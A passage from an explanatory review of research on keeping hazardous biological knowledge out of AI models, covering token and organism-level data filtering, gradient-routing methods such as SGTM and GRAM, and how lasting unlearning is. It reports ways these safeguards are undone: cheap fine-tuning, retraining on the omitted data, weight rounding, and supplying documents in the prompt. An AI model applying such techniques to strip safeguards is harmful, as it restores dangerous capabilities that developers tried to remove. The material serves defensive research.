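Both of these filters keep or remove whole documents, so one hazardous paragraph can get an entire article removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology, the most closely related field.

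Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents can preserve much more benign text. In the earlier example of a 6,000-token article with 200 hazardous tokens, a document filter that catches the article also discards 5,800 benign tokens. A token filter with 90% precision and 90% recall would remove 180 of the hazardous tokens and only 20 benign ones.

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because the word "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security depending on the sentence. Rathi and Radford's method has four steps:

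1. A *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into simpler features, processes a sample of text through an existing language model. Other models describe what each feature responds to and pick out the medical ones, about 600 in all.
2. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of these features. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that show weaker signs, so that it covers whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".
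3. A small classifier learns from these labels. It reads the text in both directions, so it can use the words after a token as well as those before it.
4. The classifier labels the full training collection.

The researchers then tried two ways of using the labels. With *loss masking*, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. *Removal* replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which hides more of the medical content but leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

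To compare token and document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on data filtered at many different thresholds. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently reduced biology ability less. They also tested models with 1.8 billion parameters on exam questions. Those trained on filtered data scored near chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no noticeable effect on other subjects. Its advantage over document filtering grew with model size.

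The experiment counts MMLU's virology questions as medicine, so it measures them as knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues left the same questions out of their score for retained knowledge, so neither study shows whether a filter can remove hazardous virology and keep the harmless part. Medicine also has a distinctive vocabulary, whereas a hazardous passage on immune evasion may use the same words as one on vaccine design. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that dual-use information is hard to filter correctly.

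The paper's best token classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens, and even a small increase in errors, created by randomly flipping some of its labels, made filtering much less effective. Training the classifier on coarser labels, with every token given the label of the sentence or document around it, made the resulting filter only slightly worse. This could help in fields where experts have time to judge whole papers but not individual words.

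Filtering could also make a model worse at recognising requests that it should refuse, as Barez and colleagues feared for unlearning. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer others. Models trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

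### Filtering genomes and proteins by organism

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of prose. Genome models learn to predict the letters of DNA, and protein models learn to fill in hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Public databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, so developers can filter by organism without judging what the sequence means. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* calls filtering the "de facto mitigation of choice" for genome models. Filtering is popular partly because developers often release these models' weights and then can't control how people use the models.

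The developers of Evo 2, a large genome model, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) reports that they kept viruses that infect bacteria. Filtering by host is easy but broad, because eukaryotes include plants and fungi as well as people. It also removes the viruses that gene therapists turn into vectors.

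The developers of ESM3-open, the public version of the protein model ESM3, left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made the model substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, with little change for other proteins.

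An organism label identifies the source of a sequence, but it doesn't show what a model could learn from it. Viruses use their hosts' cells to make proteins, and viral proteins follow the same chemistry as other proteins. A model may therefore be able to learn something about viruses from the sequences that a filter leaves in.

### What remained in Evo 2

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, looked for such knowledge in a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Their test suite, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts the sequences of human-infecting viruses, the effects of mutations on viral proteins, and how deadly different influenza strains are to mice.

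Evo 2's own predictions of mutation effects were almost useless, with an average rank correlation of 0.034 with laboratory measurements. The researchers then trained a *linear probe*, a simple statistical model that makes predictions from a network's internal activity. The probe reached about 0.16 without any change to Evo 2, which was comparable to ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. On influenza, a probe reached a correlation of 0.46.

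Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 may have learned harmful knowledge despite the filter. Their results support this only weakly. Some of a probe's success may come from the labelled examples it is trained on. To check this, the researchers also trained probes on a Llama model built for text, not DNA. The reported improvements imply that those probes scored about 0.10 on mutations and 0.26 on influenza, so more than half of each Evo 2 result did not require a model trained on genomes. Matching ESM-2 is also a low standard, because ESM-2 predicts viral mutations poorly compared with other protein models, according to Maiwald and colleagues.

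A correlation of 0.16 has little practical value. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary of the project for general readers, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe Evo 2's predictions as too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponized.

BioRiskEval also tested how narrow a filter by organism can be. The researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses from one genus (a group of closely related species) but held back one species. In both genera tested, after less than an hour of training on one AI chip, the model predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. When they held back a whole genus and trained on others in the same family, the model improved much less. In one family, perplexity on the missing genus fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless DNA. In the other, it did not fall significantly.

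A filter that removes data on one dangerous species but keeps data on its close relatives gives little protection. The developer has to remove data on at least the whole genus, including any harmless species in it.

### Comparing filtered and unfiltered protein models

No version of Evo 2 was trained on unfiltered data, so nobody can measure exactly what its filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem in October 2026 by training their own protein models with and without viral data. The models used the ESM-2 design and came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Wider filters removed proteins from viruses that infect any eukaryote, or from all viruses. The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones.

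Filtering mainly reduced performance on viral proteins, and this effect was stronger in larger models. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average rank correlation for viral mutations by 0.124, but hardly changed it for other proteins. The model also became 2.8 percentage points less accurate at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch each other, and 0.6 points more accurate for other proteins. From the smallest model size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral mutations, but 99% as much on non-viral ones.

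A developer who worries about one virus can't rely on the average over all of them, because the effect of filtering varied widely between families of viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for just over half of the total fall in the mutation tests, though they supply only 6 of the 31. Across nine tests on influenza's family, the average fell by only 0.018. One likely explanation is that a filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned. In a related test of how well the models predicted sequences, the unfiltered models did best on retroviruses, so filtering could reduce performance most there.

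In the two largest models, filtering worsened predictions of viral fitness, such as how well a virus grows, more than predictions of whether a viral protein stays stable. Stability depends on chemistry common to all proteins, so a model can learn much of it from non-viral sequences. Fitness depends more on how a particular virus lives, so it is harder to infer from those sequences.

A narrow filter achieved much of the effect of a broad one. In models with 650 million parameters, removing human-infecting viruses, which made up 0.11% of the training sequences, raised perplexity on viral proteins by about 11%. The widest filter removed about 42 times as many sequences and raised perplexity by about 17%. Removing only some viruses mostly harmed performance on the excluded families. This supports plans to control data by virus family, as the Biosecurity Data Levels would do.

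Fine-tuning can undo these filters. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences and almost completely restored the lost abilities. The cost rose with model size but stayed under $80 of computing time even for the largest model. Predictions for non-viral proteins became slightly worse, but this loss was far smaller than the improvement for viral proteins. Fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins also restored some of the ability to predict viral mutations, so a user with no interest in viruses could partly undo the filter by accident.

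These results come from one type of model, trained once for each combination of size and filter. The researchers trained their models for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so longer training might increase it. Their cost estimate assumes that someone already has the missing sequences, most of which are in public databases. They therefore suggest that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data that would restore what the filter removed.

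## Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

When a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it as it would from any other text. Some researchers therefore leave hazardous text in the training data but try to control where the model stores what it learns from that text. They reserve a small group of weights before training and restrict the updates so that hazardous text mainly changes those weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero, which should remove most of the hazardous knowledge.

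The approach goes back to gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The method multiplies parts of the gradient by numbers that depend on the text, and multiplying a part by zero blocks that part of the update.

In an early test on virology, Cloud and colleagues took a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words and word fragments, including "virus", "vaccine" and "antibodies", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss on papers from WMDP's biology forget set by 1.69 and the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94. The researchers then briefly trained the model on web text, and after that on two of the biology papers. This left the loss on other biology papers 0.18 above its original level and the loss on web text 0.03 above. The results suggest that the chosen units held some virology knowledge,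 but that the model also depended on them for ordinary text.

### How Selective Gradient Masking works

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more precise version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and hidden units, which process each token separately. Shilov and colleagues reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every layer of their largest model. Wybitul and colleagues later used SGTM to vary how well a network separates biology from other subjects.

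What happens during training depends on the label of the text:

| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Reserved only |
| Confidently labelled benign | Ordinary only | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For hazardous text, the algorithm calculates the gradient for every weight as usual, then sets the gradients for the ordinary weights to zero before the update. For text confidently labelled benign, it switches off the reserved weights while the model makes its prediction, which trains the model to work without them, as it will have to after deletion. The algorithm trains normally on unlabelled text, so the developer can leave uncertain cases unlabelled.

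Cloud and colleagues blocked the error signal as it passed back through the network, which also distorted updates to other weights. SGTM lets the signal through and cancels only the unwanted updates. This made a large difference in the Wikipedia experiment described next, where a model trained with their method finished at about the level that a model trained on filtered data had reached after 20% of its training.

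### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier. They treated a random 10% of the remaining text as confidently benign and left the rest unlabelled. They used medicine, chemistry and earth science as the adjacent domains.

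They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed all articles in the adjacent domains. To make the losses easier to interpret, they worked out how much less computation an ordinary model, trained on all of Wikipedia, would need to reach the same loss. A high figure means the model is much worse at the subject than the ordinary model.

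| Method | Biology | Adjacent domains | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The paper also reports a 6% penalty in general knowledge for SGTM. The filters have negative penalties because their models trained for the same number of steps, with extra general articles replacing those filtered out.

SGTM beats the strict filter on both biology and the adjacent domains, but its advantage over the weak filter is less clear. SGTM removed more biology than the weak filter did: an ordinary model needs only 1% of its training to match SGTM's performance on biology, and 5% to match the weak filter's. However, SGTM also did much more damage in medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues argue that it offers the better trade-off because, at any given loss on the adjacent domains, its loss on biology was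 higher. That is a fair comparison of the methods, but a developer with a fixed budget who wants the model to keep as much medical knowledge as possible might still choose the weak filter.

SGTM removed more biology knowledge than the weak filter did, partly because the model trained on the filtered data could still learn biology from the medical articles the filter kept. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with military topics as the target. SGTM also withstood retraining far better than RMU.

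With these settings, even the undeleted model would serve users who need biology poorly, because its biology was only as good as an ordinary model's after 15% of training. A looser version, which reserved more units and let biology text update some shared weights, matched an ordinary model at 70% of training before deletion. After deletion it fell to 12%, which was still higher than either filtered model.

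### Why unlabelled text does less harm

SGTM's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Unlabelled hazardous text can update any weight, but most of what the model learns from it ends up in the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. Their explanation is that labelled text first builds features in the reserved weights. Those features then help the model predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the ordinary weights to correct.

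Training puts much less pressure on the ordinary weights to learn the content of an unlabelled virology passage if the reserved weights already encode the subject. Training pushes up the correct next word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. In a hypothetical case, the ordinary weights alone would give the word a probability of 0.2, for a push of 0.8. With the reserved weights also contributing, the probability might be 0.9, which reduces the push to 0.1.

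Shilov and colleagues measured absorption with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left the labels off 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the ordinary weights. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data.

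Shilov and colleagues also measured how much Spanish and English text changed each set of weights in a trained model with the masking turned off. Spanish produced much larger relative updates than English in the reserved weights, but in the ordinary weights the updates from the two languages were almost the same size. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked, and they suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

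Spanish and English are much easier to tell apart than hazardous virology and vaccine research. Absorption depends on which topics have similar representations in the network, and these may not match what the developer considers hazardous. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in a model's internal state, but that position also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Unlabelled articles about vaccines could likewise add knowledge to the weights reserved for hazardous virology, and deleting those weights would remove it. This may explain some of the damage SGTM does to a model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry, although nobody has tested that.

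### A separate module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), adds a group of extra neurons, or module, to every layer for each subject. The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. The programming language Lisp stood in for specialist code because it is rare in ordinary training data. In each layer, a module was a tenth as wide as the main block of neurons, called the core.

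When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. Training updates the virology module on every batch of this text, but updates the core and the other shared weights on only about half of the batches. On general text, training always updates the core, and in a fifth of the batches it also runs and updates a randomly chosen module. This trains the core to work with or without a module.

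Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run yields 16 configurations for different users, whereas filtering would need 16 runs.

Roland and colleagues found that when the core learned from specialist text more often, the model was better at the subjects they wanted to keep, but deleting a module removed less knowledge. They tested this on children's stories, with story topics in place of hazardous subjects. Each model's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model. When the core never learned from the specialist stories, models scored 0.88 on topics whose module was on and 0.69 on topics whose module was off. When the core always learned from them, the scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89.

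The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each specialist subject. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the specialist ones, so that a module would not simply learn the format of a paper. Matching the format avoids the mismatch in style that Lee and colleagues suspected in WMDP's forget and retain sets.

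Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, and performance on general text stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. GRAM did slightly better than filtering on subjects whose modules were kept, perhaps because it had learned from all four subjects. It also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, and it performed similarly to filtering at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

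A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in this experiment. It trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each subject. GRAM did better when the researchers turned on all four subjects together. Its virology performance stayed the same as with the virology module alone, whereas combining the adapters made the other model worse at everything. The main results cover only six of the sixteen configurations: the core alone, the core with each single module, and the core with all four modules.

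The other difference appeared when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues trained smaller, 400-million-parameter models after removing the labels from half the data. The filter and the LoRA method treated unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM let the core and every module learn from it. The table uses the same scoring as the story experiment, with all modules or adapters turned off.

| Method | Specialist subjects (lower means more removed) | General text |
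|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| LoRA | 0.85 | not given |

GRAM removed much more but slightly reduced general performance. Absorption is probably the reason it removed more, although Roland and colleagues have not examined the mechanism directly.

The experiment made GRAM's task easier in one respect, because the missing labels were unrelated to what the text said. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as a hazardous passage in a paper on another topic. The module may have learned little from labelled text that resembles such a passage, so absorption could be weaker for the text the classifier misses. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question in a blog post about the paper. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a similar method could remove unwanted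 behaviours even when the detector consistently missed certain kinds. This is somewhat encouraging, but behaviours may not separate in the same way as knowledge.

### What forced separation costs

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) raise the most direct objection to blocking gradients. They wanted to stop a small model from memorising stories that appeared many times in its training data, so they let the repeated stories update only one group of neurons and all other stories update only the rest. Even with all its neurons in place, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did, because the general neurons had learned none of what was useful in the repeated stories. Deleting the neurons reserved for repeated stories made its predictions even worse.

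The second problem arises because both groups of neurons contribute to the same predictions. During training, the general neurons adjust to the output of the reserved ones, so they perform badly when that output is removed. Ghosal and colleagues call this *co-adaptation* and found that it grew as training went on.

The first problem should be milder for hazardous knowledge. Repeated stories made up about 39% of the training examples in Ghosal and colleagues' small dataset, whereas each of GRAM's specialist subjects made up 0.25% of the text. SGTM and GRAM also guard against co-adaptation by training the ordinary weights on some text with the reserved ones off. GRAM's story experiment shows why this is needed. When a module always ran alongside general text, the core's score after deletion fell to 0.79, compared with about 0.93 at moderate settings.

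The same researchers later proposed an alternative in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026). A shared group of neurons learns from all text, and each source also gets its own small, partly overlapping set of extra neurons. Facts found in only one source tend to collect in that source's neurons, and facts common to many sources in the shared ones. A model with 1 billion parameters could forget a single Wikipedia article while keeping related facts from other articles, and it matched an ordinary model on four standard benchmarks. This suits a publisher who wants one article removed, but hazardous knowledge often appears in many papers. A developer would have to treat all of them as one source, which again requires deciding where the hazardous topic ends.

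It is also unclear what GRAM's results mean in practice, because they measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks. A score of 0.60 on specialist text after deletion may overstate how much specialist knowledge remains, because much of a virology paper is ordinary English. In one example sentence about a herpes virus, deleting the module raised the loss mainly on technical words such as "latency" and "viral". SGTM's results are also measured in loss, because its models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP.

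The GRAM experiment also treats the whole virology collection as knowledge to remove, so the influenza vaccine team would need the virology module switched on. The experiment shows that a model can separate virology from general text, but it does not test whether a module can hold hazardous virology while the core keeps the rest. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method where dangerous and useful abilities overlap heavily.

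Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and is not sure that it ever will. Doing so would take engineering effort, and nobody yet knows how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions or whether that training would weaken the separation between its modules.

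## Whether removal can be both narrow and lasting

Suppose a developer could take hazardous virology out of a model and leave the influenza vaccine team everything it uses. There is an argument that such a clean removal would be easy to undo:

1. Recovery is cheap when the knowledge that remains supports the knowledge that is missing.
2. A narrow removal leaves the surrounding science intact, and that science supports the missing part.
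3. The narrower the removal, therefore, the cheaper the recovery.

If this is right, every gain in selectivity reduces robustness. But "supports" can mean either that the remaining science implies the missing knowledge or only that it helps the model relearn that knowledge from new text.

### When the remaining facts imply the missing one

The argument is strongest where the missing fact follows from others. A model that knows Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father can work out that Ann is Carl's grandmother, even if that last fact has been deleted. Under the definition in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), a method has *deeply* unlearned a fact only if the fact cannot be inferred, using a given set of rules, from what the model still knows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) found that models could reliably infer supposedly forgotten facts by chaining together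 supporting facts that other methods had left behind. Its own method searches for a minimal set of facts whose removal breaks every chain it has found.

In a family tree, the set of facts that must be removed to keep one from being deduced can be very small. Scientific facts, however, tend to support many conclusions at once. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with animals. Suppose a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer can make a model forget tigers, but a user can then describe one using features the model still knows. Removing "striped" as well would make this harder, but the model would also lose zebras, so a lasting removal of this kind of knowledge can't be narrow.

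### Details that have to come from outside

Many practical details, like the number of fevers in a vaccine trial, cannot be derived from general science. Suppose a laboratory labels its vaccine strains with codes drawn at random from 1,024 possibilities. A model that has lost one code needs log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of new information to recover it, equivalent to ten yes-or-no answers, because no knowledge of virology reveals which code belongs to which strain. A model can recover a derivable fact by reasoning alone. Most details probably fall between these two cases. If general science rules out all but 32 of 1,024 possible values for a detail, the model still needs 5 bits.

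The main reply to this argument is that if the science does not imply a detail, a developer can remove the detail and keep all the science, and the detail would still have to come from outside the model.

The reply has limits, though, because ten bits is very little information, and the protection depends on how hard it is to get those bits from a source or by experiment. Someone who tested the options one at a time would need about 500 attempts on average, but if each experiment could rule out half of the remaining options, ten would be enough. Designing such experiments takes general science, so the surrounding knowledge may make even arbitrary details easier to recover, though how much easier is conjecture.

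The reply also assumes that the ten bits have left the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to measure, in bits, how much a model absorbs from its training data. The method adds up the model's prediction error on each new example during training, then subtracts the finished model's error on the same examples. This is meant to distinguish teaching a model something from bringing out what it already had. For example, suppose an unlearned model has to recover 100 unrelated codes that together contain 1,000 bits. If it can produce all of them after absorbing only 50 bits, the other 950 bits were still in the model.

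### What retraining brings back

Retraining is a cruder way to test whether the knowledge is gone. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. Some had gone through *circuit breaking*, which adjusts a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity. These models quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models gained none. Wikipedia is an unlikely source of expert virology, so most of the regained knowledge must still have been in the weights.

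The researchers then trained the filtered models on the biology papers in WMDP's forget set. The filtering remained effective for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as the safeguards added after training. The models had also kept their knowledge of basic biology.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering as a way to remove medical knowledge. They left out the most medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the omitted documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

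The table compares these results with those for Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM, which confine knowledge to parts of a model that a developer can delete. It also includes MaxEnt, which makes an already trained model as uncertain as possible about a subject. "Full recovery" means the model predicts text on the subject as well as a model trained on all the data.

| Study and subject | Method | Retraining on the subject (tokens) | Result |
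|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, hazardous biology | Filtering | about 300M | Resisted throughout |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology in Wikipedia | RMU | 13M | Full recovery |
| | Weak filter | 85M | Full recovery |
| | Strict filter | 92M | Full recovery |
| | Selective Gradient Masking | 92M | Full recovery |
| Roland and colleagues, four specialist subjects | Filtering or GRAM | about 0.5M each | Mostly held |
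| | MaxEnt | about 0.5M each | Almost full recovery |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | Filtering | 0.10M | Full recovery |
| | Filtering, then RMU | 0.15M | Full recovery |
| | Token filtering | 0.23M | Full recovery |
| | Filtering with gradient ascent | 2.09M | Full recovery |

The token counts are comparable only within a study. Filtering withstood 300 million tokens of further training in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment and 0.1 million in Glarou and Jaggi's, probably because the two measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested the model on expert questions. Glarou and Jaggi stopped training once the model predicted the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model trained on web pages, and a model can probably get most of that improvement by learning the style of journal articles.

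The Wikipedia experiment comes closest to testing the argument directly. The strict filter removed medicine, chemistry and earth science along with biology, but full recovery took only 8% more text than with the weak filter, so removing much more of the neighbouring science added very little durability. Both filters were also durable relative to the size of the subject. The biology articles came to about 137 million tokens, and the filtered models needed about two-thirds of that amount to catch up, while the RMU model needed less than a tenth.

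Selective Gradient Masking is durable partly because it makes the model slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with an early-stopped, weakly filtered model that had the same level of general knowledge, the masked model's advantage disappeared in the later stages of retraining.

RMU also counts against the argument. It erased most of Zephyr-7B's knowledge of introductory virology, yet it is among the easiest removals to undo, so narrowness can't be why it doesn't last. Ko and colleagues found that other methods also erase more neighbouring knowledge as they remove more, so few real removals match the ideal in the argument's second step.

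The result for GRAM comes from a mild test that used half a million tokens, only about 1% of what the ordinary model was trained on for each subject. Roland and colleagues expect that training on much more text would partly restore even a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues are also cautious about their own figure. Their longest attack took about 17 hours on two AI chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think collecting good text would be harder, which fits the idea that the main difficulty in recovering the knowledge is finding a source.

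Adding gradient ascent to filtering made recovery take about 20 times as much training in the largest model, which had one billion parameters, and did little extra harm to biology, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. The loss on correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone and 1.13 for filtering followed by RMU. In a model half that size, however, starting the gradient ascent late in training made the removal harder to undo but did more damage to biology. And 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used to train the largest model.

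Not every addition to filtering helps. When O'Brien and colleagues also mixed false documents about hazardous biology into the training data, their filtered models often scored higher on hazardous questions.

### Why narrower edits can last longer

More selective edits to a finished model seem to last longer. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) examined the directions in which a Llama model's activations vary most on hazardous biology text. The top 50 mostly represented general content, such as "virus", "RNA" and common English words, and also accounted for 36% of the variation on benign text. Of the changes that older unlearning methods made in the analysed directions, 33–41% were in these 50. Retraining made 34% of its changes there. This fits Sondej and Yang's suggestion, from their tests of CIR, that retraining repairs the general features that careless unlearning breaks.

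RepSelect makes only about 6% of its changes there. CIR removed such directions entirely, but RepSelect scales each one down according to its strength before updating the weights. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest on its list keeps a tenth of its size.

To compare methods fairly, the researchers stopped each one when it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by the same small amount. They then retrained the models on some of the unwanted material and tested them on the rest. Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect lowered the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method, and MMLU scores stayed within 1–2% of the original. The remaining science and fresh facts from the same field did little to bring back the tested facts, contrary to what the argument predicts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026)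 also found less recovery when unlearning targeted the weaker components of a model's activations, with forgetting held equal and similar loss on Wikipedia.

The evidence has the same two gaps as the test of CIR. The retraining data did not include the tested facts, and the general measures would hardly show a loss in virology.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) suggest why the placement of edits matters. Training on a text changes a weight only if the text activates the input to that weight. Edits to weights that respond to hazardous text but barely to benign text will therefore survive retraining on benign text. They scored 30 unlearned models by the extent to which the changes fell on such weights. The score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with how much knowledge returned, compared with −0.36 for the total size of the changes.

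But their own method, which deletes the weights it selects, also lowered general performance. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it reduced the WMDP cybersecurity score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and the score was 41.7% after retraining on benign text. MMLU fell from 78.8% to 66.8%. With RMU, MMLU hardly changed, but the cybersecurity score fell only to 47.9% and rose to 55.2% after retraining.

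*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found a similar pattern in a benchmark of facts that models can connect in several steps. No method did well on all three of forgetting, durability and general ability. PALU had the best forgetting score, 93.0%, and scored 87.1% for resisting recovery, but it halved the model's score on a test of general reasoning. RMU kept 99.2% of the model's general ability but did not remove the facts effectively.

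Some unlearning appears durable because the model has become less responsive. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* found that stronger unlearning made models less likely to recover knowledge during a conversation by making them less sensitive to the conversation itself. The paper warns against interpreting this as deeper removal.

These trade-offs are between durability and general ability, and they come from the methods used. They are not evidence that leaving a model's benign virology knowledge intact makes hazardous virology easier to recover.

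### Distillation and compression

A model can behave almost exactly like one that never learned a subject and still have the knowledge. Lee and colleagues showed this in small models, with Korean as the knowledge to remove and English as the knowledge to keep. They trained a bilingual model to copy the outputs of a model that had read only English, until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. A new network with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

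This suggests a way to make unlearning last. The developer unlearns a subject with an ordinary method, then trains a fresh network to copy the result, which is called *distillation*. The copy picks up what the unlearned model does and leaves behind what it only suppresses. Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the old weights instead of discarding them:

new weights = (1 − α) · old weights + α · β · noise

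Here β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old network it replaces, from none at 0 to all at 1. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α makes the removal more durable but requires more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. That is still a great deal of computation for a large model.

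Distillation makes a removal last but doesn't make it narrower, because the new network also copies any gaps the removal left in other knowledge. In an arithmetic test, the original model had 62% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep after RMU, compared with 80% after MaxEnt, and distillation worked less well after RMU.

Compression can accidentally reverse an unlearning edit. Developers often round a model's weights to 4 bits before release, which leaves each weight with 16 possible values. Sadhu and colleagues calculated that the smallest gap between these values in Llama-3.1-8B is about 0.00084, while gradient-based unlearning typically changes a weight by only a few millionths. Most weights therefore round to the same value they would have without unlearning. In the researchers' tests, accuracy on hazardous questions rose by a few percentage points after rounding.

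The MANSU method makes changes large enough to survive compression, which rounds the model's weights. On WMDP's biology questions, rounding lowered the edited model's accuracy by another 4 points, and its MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original model's. Compression is a much weaker test than retraining, because rounding adds no information about the removed subject.

### Information placed in front of the model

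None of these methods, filtering included, stops a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts from WMDP's biology forget set. In the "closed-book" version, the model saw only the question. In the "open-book" version, it also saw the abstract containing the answer. The filtered models lacked the facts but did well on the open-book version because they could read the abstracts. Shilov and colleagues expect models treated with Selective Gradient Masking to behave the same way.

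Shumailov and colleagues had already argued that this would defeat even perfect unlearning, because unlearning can do no better than never training on the material. They conclude that developers also need to screen a model's inputs and outputs.

Circuit breaking stopped O'Brien and colleagues' models from using the abstracts, and it worked alongside filtering. But it does this by preventing the model from processing text on the subject, which could also stop a vaccine researcher from discussing a paper with it. No combination of safeguards they tested withstood retraining combined with open-book questions.

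In the example of the codes, a user who pastes in the right document supplies all ten missing bits at once. Removal therefore protects mainly against people who don't have the document or wouldn't recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find the information with a search tool gains less from having a model read it.

### Rebuilding by reasoning

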